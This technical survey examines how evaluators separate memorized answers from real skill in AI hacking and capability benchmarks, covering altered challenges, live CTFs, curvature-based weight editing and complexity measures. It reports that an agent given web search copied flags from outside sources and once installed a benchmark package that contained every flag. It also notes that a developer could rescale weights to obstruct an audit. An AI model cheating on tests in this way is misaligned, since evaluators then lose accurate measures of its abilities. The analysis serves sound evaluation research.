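The agents scored lower mainly because they had more work to do, not because they could no longer recall memorized answers. In 97.9 percent of failures, the agent ran out of its 200,000 tokens, while in 1.1 percent it submitted three wrong flags. When the code contained all four kinds of addition, the agents ran about twice as many commands. In one run on an obfuscated challenge, a DeepSeek model recognized that the code was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it, but a syntax error in the script made it waste so much of its budget that it couldn't finish.

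The high score with new names doesn't rule out recall either. The program behaves as before, so the flag is presumably the same, and a model that had memorized the flag could still submit it.

The obfuscated versions are a better test for memorized flags, because an agent that remembers a flag doesn't need to read the code. The agents solved only about a quarter of these versions. Three of the 16 challenges, or 19 percent, require little more than running an included script, which the agents could still do after obfuscation. So the agents probably remembered few flags, unless the obfuscation also hid whatever would have triggered the memory.

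Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that good models could already solve reliably, which ruled out 16 of Cybench's 18 Python challenges. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the harder challenges, where recall would raise scores most.

### Old vulnerabilities in newer code

PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, makes larger changes to real software. It takes publicly known flaws in C and C++ projects and moves them into newer versions of the same projects:

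1. The researchers reverse the developers' fix, which gives them a code change that puts the flaw back.
2. They search the project's history for the newest version where this change still works. The known input must cause the same crash, and the developers' fix must stop it.
3. They alter the code around the flaw by renaming variables, rewriting loops, swapping blocks and adding confusing code. They also restructure part of it, for example by moving a condition into a new function. After this, the developers' original patch no longer works.
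4. They write a reference fix by hand, starting from an altered version of the original, and discard the task if the original fix didn't address the cause of the flaw.

The result was 213 tasks from 32 projects, on which DiffBLEU flagged almost none of the agents' patches as memorized.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still stopped the crash in 97.2 percent of tasks, compared with 97.3 percent on SEC-bench. If it had relied on remembered patches in SEC-bench, its score should have fallen when those patches no longer worked. The nearly unchanged score suggests that its ability to stop crashes transfers, although the two benchmarks contain different flaws.

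Stopping one crash is a weak test of a patch, however. Shen and colleagues also checked whether each patch blocked other inputs that exploited the same flaw and whether the program still handled normal inputs correctly. Codex met this stricter standard on only 59.2 percent of the tasks. The drop from 97 to 59 percent comes from the stricter scoring, so it does not measure memorization. To measure memorization, an evaluator would have to test the agent on the same flaws in both the original and the altered code, with the same checks. Even then, an agent that remembered the idea behind the original fix might adapt it to the altered code.

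### Allowing for a change in difficulty

As with extraction, a **clean reference model** can show how much harder the new versions are. The evaluator gives both versions to both models and calculates

excess fall = (suspect model's original score − its new score) − (reference model's original score − its new score).

Suppose the suspect model's score falls from 80 to 60 percent and the reference model's from 70 to 65 percent. The reference model had no memorized answers to lose, so its 5-point fall estimates the added difficulty. The suspect model's excess fall, 20 − 5 = 15 points, estimates the effect of exposure.

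This assumes that the change is equally hard for both models. If the new version has longer code and the suspect model is unusually bad at reading long code, the calculation will wrongly count this weakness as memorization.

The assumption is especially doubtful when the models start from very different scores. If the reference model falls from 6 to 3 percent, it loses 3 points, which is half its score. A suspect model starting at 80 percent would be expected to fall to 77 percent if it lost the same number of points, or to 40 percent if it lost the same proportion. A useful reference model therefore needs to be about as capable as the suspect model, but such models are hard to find because those old enough to be clean are usually weaker.

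The calculation also needs many items, because it combines the random errors of four scores. If the four scores were independent, the 15-point estimate would have a standard error of about 9 points with 100 items in each version, and about 14 points with Cybench's 40. The estimate would be twice its standard error with about 150 items, although somewhat fewer may be enough when each new item is a version of an old one.

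Human test-takers can also show whether new items are harder. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compared little-known Chinese riddles with newly written ones. People did about equally well on both, so a model that does much worse on the new riddles has probably memorized some of the old ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did about equally well on both and beat the human participants on the new ones. The paper calls the gap between old and new items a "lower bound" on memorization, because a model that has memorized the old riddles and can also solve new ones will show no gap. This is not a serious drawback for a dangerous-capability evaluation, since such a model has the skill.

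A clean reference model can't correct for new items that are too similar to the old ones, because the suspect model may pass the new items as a result of its exposure to the old ones. For example, after Olmo 3 was trained on rewritten versions of half the MuSR mysteries, its score rose equally on both halves. An evaluator who used the other half as fresh items would therefore have found no sign of contamination.

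### Anthropic's remix of CharXiv

Anthropic used altered items to check Claude Mythos Preview's score on CharXiv Reasoning, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers. The company had filtered the benchmark's images out of the training data. But when it searched the pretraining text for items with distinctive answers, it found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs.

Anthropic then rewrote 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest series in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview scored 83.2 percent on the originals and 85.1 percent on the variants, according to *Section 6* of an online digest of the system card. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored higher on the variants. Anthropic concludes that contamination is unlikely to have contributed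 meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

This is good evidence against a large effect, because a model that depended on stored answers would have got many of the variants wrong. It can't rule out a small effect, because the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 5 points if they were independent. All three models did better on the variants, so the variants may have been slightly easier, which could have hidden some memorization. The other two models may have seen CharXiv too, so they can't serve as clean references.

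Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, drawn from sources such as university exams and textbooks. Many of the images were in the training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Anthropic could easily make variants of similar difficulty for only a few of the questions, such as those about charts, and it thought that testing those alone would give a biased picture. It therefore left MMMU-Pro out of the system card. This was reasonable for one of many general benchmarks, but a developer that dropped a dangerous-capability test would need another test of the same risk.

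### Newly written tasks

Evaluators can also write new tasks from scratch or use an exam that takes place after training. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after the model's training cutoff. It scored 97.6 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The model can't have memorized the solutions, so the result is strong evidence of skill at this kind of mathematics. But the exam has only six problems. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each, which reduces the effect of luck on individual attempts but doesn't make the set of problems more representative.

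Writing realistic hacking tasks is slow. For the AI Cyber Challenge, a US competition for automated security systems, experts wrote 63 new flaws by hand. Shen and colleagues consider writing flaws by hand too expensive to do on a large scale, so they transplanted old ones instead.

The security testing company Irregular bases the tasks in its benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, on real attacks. It says its staff analyse an incident, map the attacker's decisions and options, and build a new environment that poses similar problems. The new environment prevents a model from replaying exact commands or submitting a known flag. But the model may have read public reports about the incident and remember the sequence of attacks that worked. Irregular's claim that its method ensures the benchmark tests reasoning rather than memorization is therefore too strong.

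Another drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for errors or hidden shortcuts. The same is true in other fields, for example of laboratory protocols that biologists write for a test and never publish.

### Live competitions

Live CTF competitions provide a steady supply of new challenges. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) lets several AI agents enter the same competition at once. Giving each agent its own team would distort the rankings, but on a shared team, one agent's success would mark the challenge as solved for the others. CTFusion therefore puts a program between the agents and the competition's website. The program tracks each agent's progress separately, forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, and checks later submissions itself.

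Lee and colleagues entered five competitions in July and August 2025. They combined three models with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. They also gave the same agents 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses material from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

| Model | Reused challenges | Live challenges |
|---|---|---|
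| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

The agents did more than twice as well on the reused challenges. Many of these had public write-ups before the models' training cutoffs, so memorization may explain part of the gap.

The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks CTF competitions, weights each event based on participation, results and community votes. The average weight was 39.64 for the live events and 31.64 for the reused ones. These weights are only a rough guide to an event's difficulty, and they don't measure how hard individual challenges are. The ratio between the two scores was also nearly the same for all three models, at 2.2 to 2.4. Harder live challenges would produce this pattern, although similar exposure to the old write-ups could too.

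The numbers of solved challenges were also small. The published percentages imply 176 live challenges, and each combination of model and agent program solved between 9 and 17 of them. All six combinations did better on the reused challenges, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they all attempted the same two sets. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as "suggestive rather than conclusive". A comparison with earlier editions of the same five competitions would probably have reduced the difference in difficulty.

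In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" and to rely on its own reasoning. Its average score with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the reused challenges fell from 13.6 to 9.7 percent. They attribute this largely to contamination. But taken literally, the instruction forbids everything the model has learned about hacking, and nobody knows whether a model can ignore a memorized answer when told to. The drop is also only 14 fewer solved challenges out of 360, which could be due to chance.

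Live challenges have a clearer advantage against lookup because they usually have no published solutions. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its score on the reused challenges rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag from an outside source. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

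The CTFusion scores no longer reflect what AI can do. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that frontier agents now reliably solve many kinds of challenge in live competitions, including most standard attacks on compiled programs. Since these agents can't have seen the answers, this is strong evidence that their skills transfer to new challenges. The paper attributes their success at attacking web browsers to the large amount of published research on the subject. Knowledge of that research also comes from training, but unlike a memorized flag, it would help in a real attack.

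Comparing a model's results on old and live challenges doesn't show which of the old ones it solved from memory. Milner and colleagues point out that such results describe groups of attempts, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model recalled a particular flag has to check the transcript.

### New items don't stay new

Once contestants publish write-ups of a live competition, its challenges are no safer than those in Cybench. Private tasks can leak too. When an evaluator tests a model through a company's service, the company receives the text of the tasks, which could end up in later training data unless the company agrees to exclude it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that PatchBench could leak in the same way, but they can repeat their procedure with newly discovered flaws.

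New tests can also become too easy before they leak. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be "challenging for years are saturated in months". When nearly every model gets nearly everything right, comparing scores on old and new items reveals little.

Holding back a random half of the new items, as suggested earlier for membership inference, also lets evaluators check directly for leaks. If a later model scores much higher on the half in regular use, the answers to that half have probably leaked. The reserved half is fully reliable for only one such check, because the check exposes it too.

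## Loss curvature and the removal of memorized content from weights

New and altered test items make memorized answers useless. Anyone who has a model's weights can instead try removing the memorized content and giving the model the same test again. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that uses measurements of the loss's curvature to decide what to remove, so it doesn't require a list of the texts to remove.

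### From slope to curvature

The slope of a model's loss is the rate at which the loss changes as the weights change. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so in a well-trained model the slope is close to zero in most directions. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In such a model, a small step in a direction of high curvature raises the loss sharply, while a step of the same size in a direction of low curvature barely changes it.

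A "direction" here usually means changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Where the slope is zero, moving a distance d in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about

½ × c × d².

A move of 0.1 therefore adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100.

### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Earlier research found that the loss on a memorized example tends to have sharp curvature, since a small change to the weights that store an exact answer can spoil the recall and sharply raise the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues, however, remove memorized content by deleting the directions in weight space where the loss is flattest. This is compatible with the earlier finding because they consider the average loss over many examples rather than the loss on a single one.

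Suppose the average covers 1,000 examples:

| Direction | Curvature on each example that uses it | Examples that use it | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all examples | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Stores one memorized answer | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Supports a rare skill | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

The direction that stores the answer is a hundred times sharper than the shared direction on the example it stores, but ten times flatter on average across all examples. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, that different memorized examples mostly use different directions, so each one's contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to the size of the dataset. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) supports this account by showing that wrong labels add weight to weak or unused directions while a network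 is memorizing them.

The third row matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because the edit could remove a real skill along with memorized answers. Few examples depend on a flat direction, so a skill that few texts require, such as exploiting an unusual kind of software flaw, can look even flatter than a memorized answer. The edit might also leave in place a memorized answer that appears several times in the data. If ten of the 1,000 examples were copies of the memorized one, its direction would have an average curvature of 1, the same as the shared direction.

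### Finding and removing the flat components

A complete description of curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues instead use Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced as a way to speed up training. K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its curvature as

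F ≈ G ⊗ A.

A records how the matrix's inputs vary together. G does the same for the gradients at the matrix's outputs, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each output. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the full table would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have 137 million.

The edit has four steps:

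1. Run the model on a sample of text, about 20 million tokens in this case, and calculate A and G for each matrix to be edited.
2. Find the main directions of variation (eigenvectors) in each table. Each direction vⱼ in A has a strength μⱼ, and each direction uᵢ in G has a strength λᵢ.
3. Split the weight matrix into components, one for every pair of directions. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢ × μⱼ.
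4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

Suppose the strengths are 3 and 1 in G and 4 and 1 in A. The four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60 percent of the curvature means deleting all but the first component.

In the main experiments, which used OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept 60 percent of the curvature in two weight matrices in each of three late layers. They chose the layers by trying combinations on texts they knew the model had memorized, so the full procedure requires such texts even though the ranking does not.

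### What the edited models could no longer recite

The researchers measured recitation by giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it could continue it. The first set of texts came from the training data, and the model had to continue a 64-token opening with the exact next 48 tokens. The second set consisted of famous historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The unedited model could recite nearly all of the texts.

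The table compares K-FAC with two other methods. BalancedSubnet takes a list of texts to forget and learns from it which weights to switch off. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits each matrix into components, but it ranks them by their size in the matrix and uses no data. The perplexity figures are for ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Model and edit | Training texts recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
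|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

K-FAC suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet, whose list of text to remove didn't include them. This matters to an evaluator who doesn't know which answers leaked and so can't list them. But SVD, which doesn't measure curvature, did almost as well as K-FAC on the 7B model, so the 7B results are weak evidence that curvature is the best way to choose what to remove. K-FAC's advantage over SVD was clearer on the 1B model.

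All three edits also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. For the 7B model, the K-FAC edit raised the loss by about 0.18 per token.

These figures may overstate how much the model forgot, because a single wrong token counts as a failure to recite. Shifting the position of the prompts roughly doubled the average length of text that the K-FAC model reproduced exactly, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect some to return after further training.

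An experiment with images gives stronger evidence that the edit can separate memory from skill. The researchers trained an image classifier on pictures, 10 percent of which had random labels. The classifier could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the K-FAC edit, it gave the memorized label to 3.5 percent of these pictures, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label to 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. SVD removed as many memorized labels but recovered fewer true ones, and barely improved accuracy on new pictures.

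### Why facts and arithmetic suffer

Language models rarely divide so neatly into memory and skill. The K-FAC edit had very different effects on different abilities of OLMo 2 7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
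| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The model did much worse on trivia when it had to recall the facts than when it could read them. Accuracy seems to have fallen most on rare facts. It fell by 78 percent of its original value on the chief executives of companies but changed little on the largest cities of countries. The researchers used results from an older model, trained on different data, to rank the kinds of fact by how common they were, so the ranking is approximate.

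In one GSM8K problem, the edited model worked out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using exactly the same words as the original model. Its method was still right, but it added the three numbers incorrectly and gave a total of 220 instead of 260.

This doesn't show that the model had memorized the sum. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may store many arithmetic results as facts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. The edit would damage either the stored facts or the machinery.

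On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the effects also varied by subject. Scores stayed at about 26 percent in computer science but fell from 47.8 to 45.3 percent in biology and from 16.3 to 12.0 percent in chemistry. An edited model's score might therefore drop more on a chemical-weapons test than on a hacking test for reasons unrelated to leaked answers.

### The choice of data

The curvature of a direction also depends on the data used to measure it. Bernstein and colleagues studied this in a small image classifier, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC.

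The researchers first added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to the training set. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the directions with the sharpest loss curvature gave nearly full accuracy on real pictures but less than 30 percent on the memorized noise. In the last layer, curvature did not separate the two, so an edit there would have damaged accuracy on both equally.

They then trained a network with wrong labels on 10 percent of its real pictures. In one late layer, the sharpest directions favoured the correctly labelled pictures when they measured curvature on those pictures alone. The separation became much weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. It broke down across the whole network. A leaked test question is probably more like a mislabelled picture than noise, since it looks like an ordinary question and only its stored answer is unusual.

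If the text used to measure curvature contains little about hacking, the model's hacking skill may look flat and the edit may remove it. Adding hundreds of old CTF write-ups would protect the skill, but might also protect the memorized answers in them. For a hacking evaluation, the evaluator could instead use hacking material published after the model's training ended, which requires the same skill but shouldn't contain the old answers. This suggestion is untested, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation they found may change in larger models.

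Even with suitable data, some useful directions may look just like memorized ones. In a simple, exactly solvable linear model, deleting flat directions improved predictions only when enough of the training labels were wrong. When few were wrong, it was best to delete nothing, because losing weak but useful features outweighed the benefit.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raise a more basic objection: two networks can compute exactly the same thing and have very different curvature. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. The correct overall factor is 6, and the loss is

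½ × (w₁ × w₂ − 6)².

When the network's output is correct, the curvature is w₂² in the direction of w₁ and w₁² in the direction of w₂. The table shows two such networks.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output for input x | Curvature for w₁ | Curvature for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6x | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6x | 1 | 36 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but the loss curves more sharply along w₁ in the first and along w₂ in the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that a similar rescaling can make a common type of network arbitrarily sharp without changing its behaviour. A difference in raw sharpness between two models may therefore reflect how their weights are scaled.

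The K-FAC edit is less sensitive to rescaling the weights because it compares components within one matrix. If someone doubles every weight in a matrix and halves those in the next to compensate, all the estimated curvatures in the first matrix change by the same factor, so their ranking and the choice of components to delete stay the same.

Rescaling single neurons is a bigger problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that in many modern language models, one can multiply a neuron's incoming "up" weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. This alters some rows of the matrix but not others, so it can change K-FAC's directions and their ranking. The edit could therefore make two models that behaved identically behave differently.

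This doesn't invalidate the results on OLMo 2, which were measured on the model as its developers trained it. But a developer who wanted to obstruct an audit could rescale the neurons before handing over the weights. An evaluator could check for this weakness by rescaling neurons at random, repeating the edit, and seeing whether the test scores change.

### Running a dangerous-capability test before and after

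No published study appears to have used the K-FAC edit to measure how much of a dangerous-capability score comes from memory. The closest results on such a test come from unlearning, which tries to remove a capability. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity cut its score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. Because the method targeted hazardous knowledge in general, the WMDP drop could have occurred whether or not the model had memorized any test answers.

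A fall in score after the K-FAC edit would be just as ambiguous. The edit might have removed the leaked answers, or it might have removed background knowledge that a real attacker would also need, such as how a network protocol works. It might also have damaged the model more generally. Exploits for compiled programs often require exact arithmetic on memory addresses, so a model that can no longer add reliably could fail even a challenge that was not in its training data.

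The closest precedent for a before-and-after test of contamination uses a different edit. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on various data, including half of the GSM8K test questions. They compared contaminated and clean models to find about 5,000 neurons that seemed responsible for the inflated scores, then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from the original model. The table gives scores on the leaked half of the test.

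| Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| With one copy of the test questions | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| With five copies | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| With GSM8K's practice questions instead | 35.0% | 28.5% |

The method removed most of the inflation and left the clean model almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in the last row to the loss of familiarity with the question format, but training on the practice questions had also raised the model's score on a separate mathematics test from 16.7 to 24.6 percent. Replacing neurons with their earlier versions can remove real skill gained in fine-tuning along with memorized answers.

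*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) later applied the same method to three newer models and found much more damage. Scores on a benchmark that hadn't leaked fell by 6 to 26 points. One Qwen model scored 67.0 percent on a set of MMLU questions when fine-tuned without them and 90.5 percent when they leaked. Suppressing the neurons lowered the second score to 41.6 percent, which was further from 67.0 percent than the inflated score had been. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such an error would badly understate the risk.

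Chai and colleagues' own method makes small changes to the model's representation of each question, which are trained to make the model's answers resemble those it gave before fine-tuning. It lowered scores by only 1 to 4 points on the benchmarks that hadn't leaked. But it needs an earlier, cleaner version of the model, which doesn't exist if the answers leaked during pretraining. K-FAC has the advantage of not needing one.

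A useful K-FAC test would therefore need new items of the same kind as the old ones, along with separate tests of background facts and arithmetic. The evaluator should also damage a copy of the model in some other way, for example by deleting random components until its perplexity rises by the same amount. The results might point to one of these explanations:

| Change after the K-FAC edit | Most likely explanation |
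|---|---|
| Old items fall much more than new ones | Lost answers |
| Old and new items fall, along with recalled facts, but reasoning holds up | Lost background knowledge |
| Everything falls, about as much as in the randomly damaged copy | General damage |
| Nothing falls | Skill, or answers that the edit missed |

The last row is ambiguous because the edited 7B model could still recite 16 percent of the quotations, and a CTF flag can be as short as the quotation endings the model had to supply.

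A model may score higher on old challenges than on new ones because it memorized answers or because the old ones are easier. The edit could help an evaluator distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the old challenges and 45 percent of the new ones, and the edited version solves 35 percent of each. If the old challenges were only easier, some gap should remain, so its disappearance suggests that memorized answers produced it. This is not conclusive, because the edit might lower scores on easy and hard challenges by different amounts. The evaluator could check for this by running the same edit on a model that has seen neither set.

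## Complexity measures for the whole network

The K-FAC edit relies on the curvature of particular directions in a model's weights. Other methods measure the complexity of the whole network with a single number. A network that has memorized its training data should contain more information than one that has learned a general rule, so a good measure of that information might distinguish the two.

### Rules and exceptions

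Suppose someone has to send a list that labels every number from 1 to 1,000 as odd or even. If the labels are correct, a one-sentence rule is enough. If they came from coin tosses, no rule shortens the message, and it has to contain all 1,000 labels at one bit each. If ten labels are wrong, the message must contain the rule and a list of the ten exceptions, each of which takes about 10 bits to identify.

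The minimum description length principle uses this idea to choose between models. In its simplest version, the two-part code, the best model is the one with the smallest total of

bits for the model + bits for the data given the model.

The second part is the model's total loss over all the data, in bits. Memorizing an exception shortens the second part but lengthens the first.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tried this on tiny networks that predict strings such as "aaabbb", with equal numbers of a's and b's. The networks were small enough for the researchers to write out every unit, connection and weight in bits. They started from a network that solved the task exactly and searched for alternatives that fitted the training strings better, with or without a standard penalty on large weights.

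| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | Excess loss on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 0% |
| Search without a penalty | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |
| Search with a penalty on absolute weights | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 0.2% |
| Search with a penalty on squared weights | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |

Without a penalty, the search added 291 bits to the network to save 44 bits on the training data, and the resulting network did worse on the test strings. When the search minimized the total bits for the network and the training data, it kept a 139-bit network.

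Nobody knows how to find the shortest description of a language model with billions of weights. The model's file size is only an upper limit on its length, since much of the file may be redundant.

### The volume of nearby weights

One way to measure a network's complexity is by how precisely its weights have to be specified. If many nearby settings work almost as well as the trained ones, a rough description of the weights is enough. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) base a measure of this on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour.

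Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at the trained weights. As ε shrinks, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. The exponent λ is the **local learning coefficient** (LLC). A low coefficient means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are still many good settings nearby when the tolerance is very small.

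The losses x² + y² and x²y², where x and y are weights, illustrate the difference. Both are zero at the origin. The loss x² + y² is low only in a small disc around the origin, while x²y² is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. The table gives the area of each region within the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1.

| Tolerance ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
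| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by the same factor, so its coefficient is 1. The cross shrinks by a factor of 5.9 and then 7.1. This factor approaches 10, the square root of 100, so the cross's coefficient is 1/2. The approach is slow because m is 2 for this loss, which adds a logarithm to the formula.

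Halving an already small tolerance takes about λ more bits of precision. If every weight has a separate effect on the output, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so λ can be much lower for them.

Counting the directions of curvature in the loss doesn't work as a complexity measure. At the origin, x²y² has no curvature in any direction, so the count would be zero even though both weights affect the loss. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses a similar example to argue for measuring volume instead. The coefficient also stays the same when someone rescales the weights without changing the network's behaviour, so the rescaling objection to curvature doesn't apply to it.

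Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to description length. They prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a two-part code whose extra cost, compared with knowing the true source of the data, is mainly

λ × log n,

where n is the number of data points. With a million data points, a coefficient of 500 gives a cost of about 10,000 bits, and a coefficient of 50 gives about 1,000.

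### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Volume is hard to measure directly in millions of dimensions, as *learning coefficient estimation the details* points out, so researchers sample nearby weights instead. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights),

with β = 1/log n. If n is a million, nβ is about 72,400. An average rise in loss of 0.001 would then give a coefficient of about 72.

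The samples must come from a distribution that favours low loss, in which the probability of a setting is proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). In a direction where the loss is ½ × c × x², the average loss under this distribution is 1/(2nβ) for any positive curvature c. Multiplying by nβ gives ½. The loss x² + y² has two such directions, so the estimate is 1, which matches the result from the areas. A completely flat direction adds nothing to the estimate.

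Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which works much like ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data and move the weights slightly downhill.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards their starting point, so that they stay in the neighbourhood, and add random noise.
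4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Discard the early samples, taken before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.

If the steps are too small, the sampler may not explore enough of the neighbourhood, and the estimate will be too low. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate will be too high. A strong pull towards the starting point can outweigh the effect of the loss. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

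Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and are among the few networks with known coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Much less is known theoretically about the coefficients of networks people actually use. Kurumadani (2026), for example, derives upper bounds for networks with only three layers.

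They also trained an image classifier with different settings. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of each update into the next) lowered the estimated coefficient and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss couldn't have revealed this difference because it reached zero in most runs. The result supports the idea that simpler solutions generalize better. However, the true coefficients are unknown, so only the comparison between similar networks is meaningful.

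### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the coefficient on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the Pile. They compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. If the coefficient measures complexity, a checkpoint with a higher coefficient should be harder to compress.

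The main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values. For each checkpoint, the researchers found the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. They also tried factorization (replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones), adding noise, and pruning (removing parts of the network).

| Method | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
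|---|---|
| Quantization over the best range of values | Close to a straight line for selected checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98) |
| Quantization over a range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but further from a straight line |
| Factorization | Mostly as expected, but flat for the 6.9-billion-parameter model late in training |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
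| Noise of the same size for all weights | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

An R² of 0.98 means a straight line accounts for 98 percent of the variation. That is a very close fit, but the researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits, and quantization failed on the last checkpoint of two of the smaller models.

The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities generally rose during training. Urdshals and colleagues got similarly shaped curves when they plotted the results against the training step, so any other quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted well too. A better test would compare models that had the same amount of training but memorized different amounts of their training data.

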